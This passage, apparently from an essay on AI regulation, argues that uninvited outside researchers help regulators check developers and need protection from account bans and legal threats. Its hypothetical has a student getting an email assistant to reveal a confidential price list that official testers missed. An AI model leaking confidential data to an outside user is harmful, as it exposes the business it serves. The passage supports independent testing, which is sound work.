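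Uninvited researchers could help the regulator check whether such an order had worked. Suppose official testers spend a month with the email assistant's developer and report no serious flaw, and then a student with an ordinary account gets the assistant to reveal the price list in an afternoon. The regulator would know to ask what the developer had not shown its testers. But the student must be able to report the attack without losing the account or receiving a lawyer's letter.
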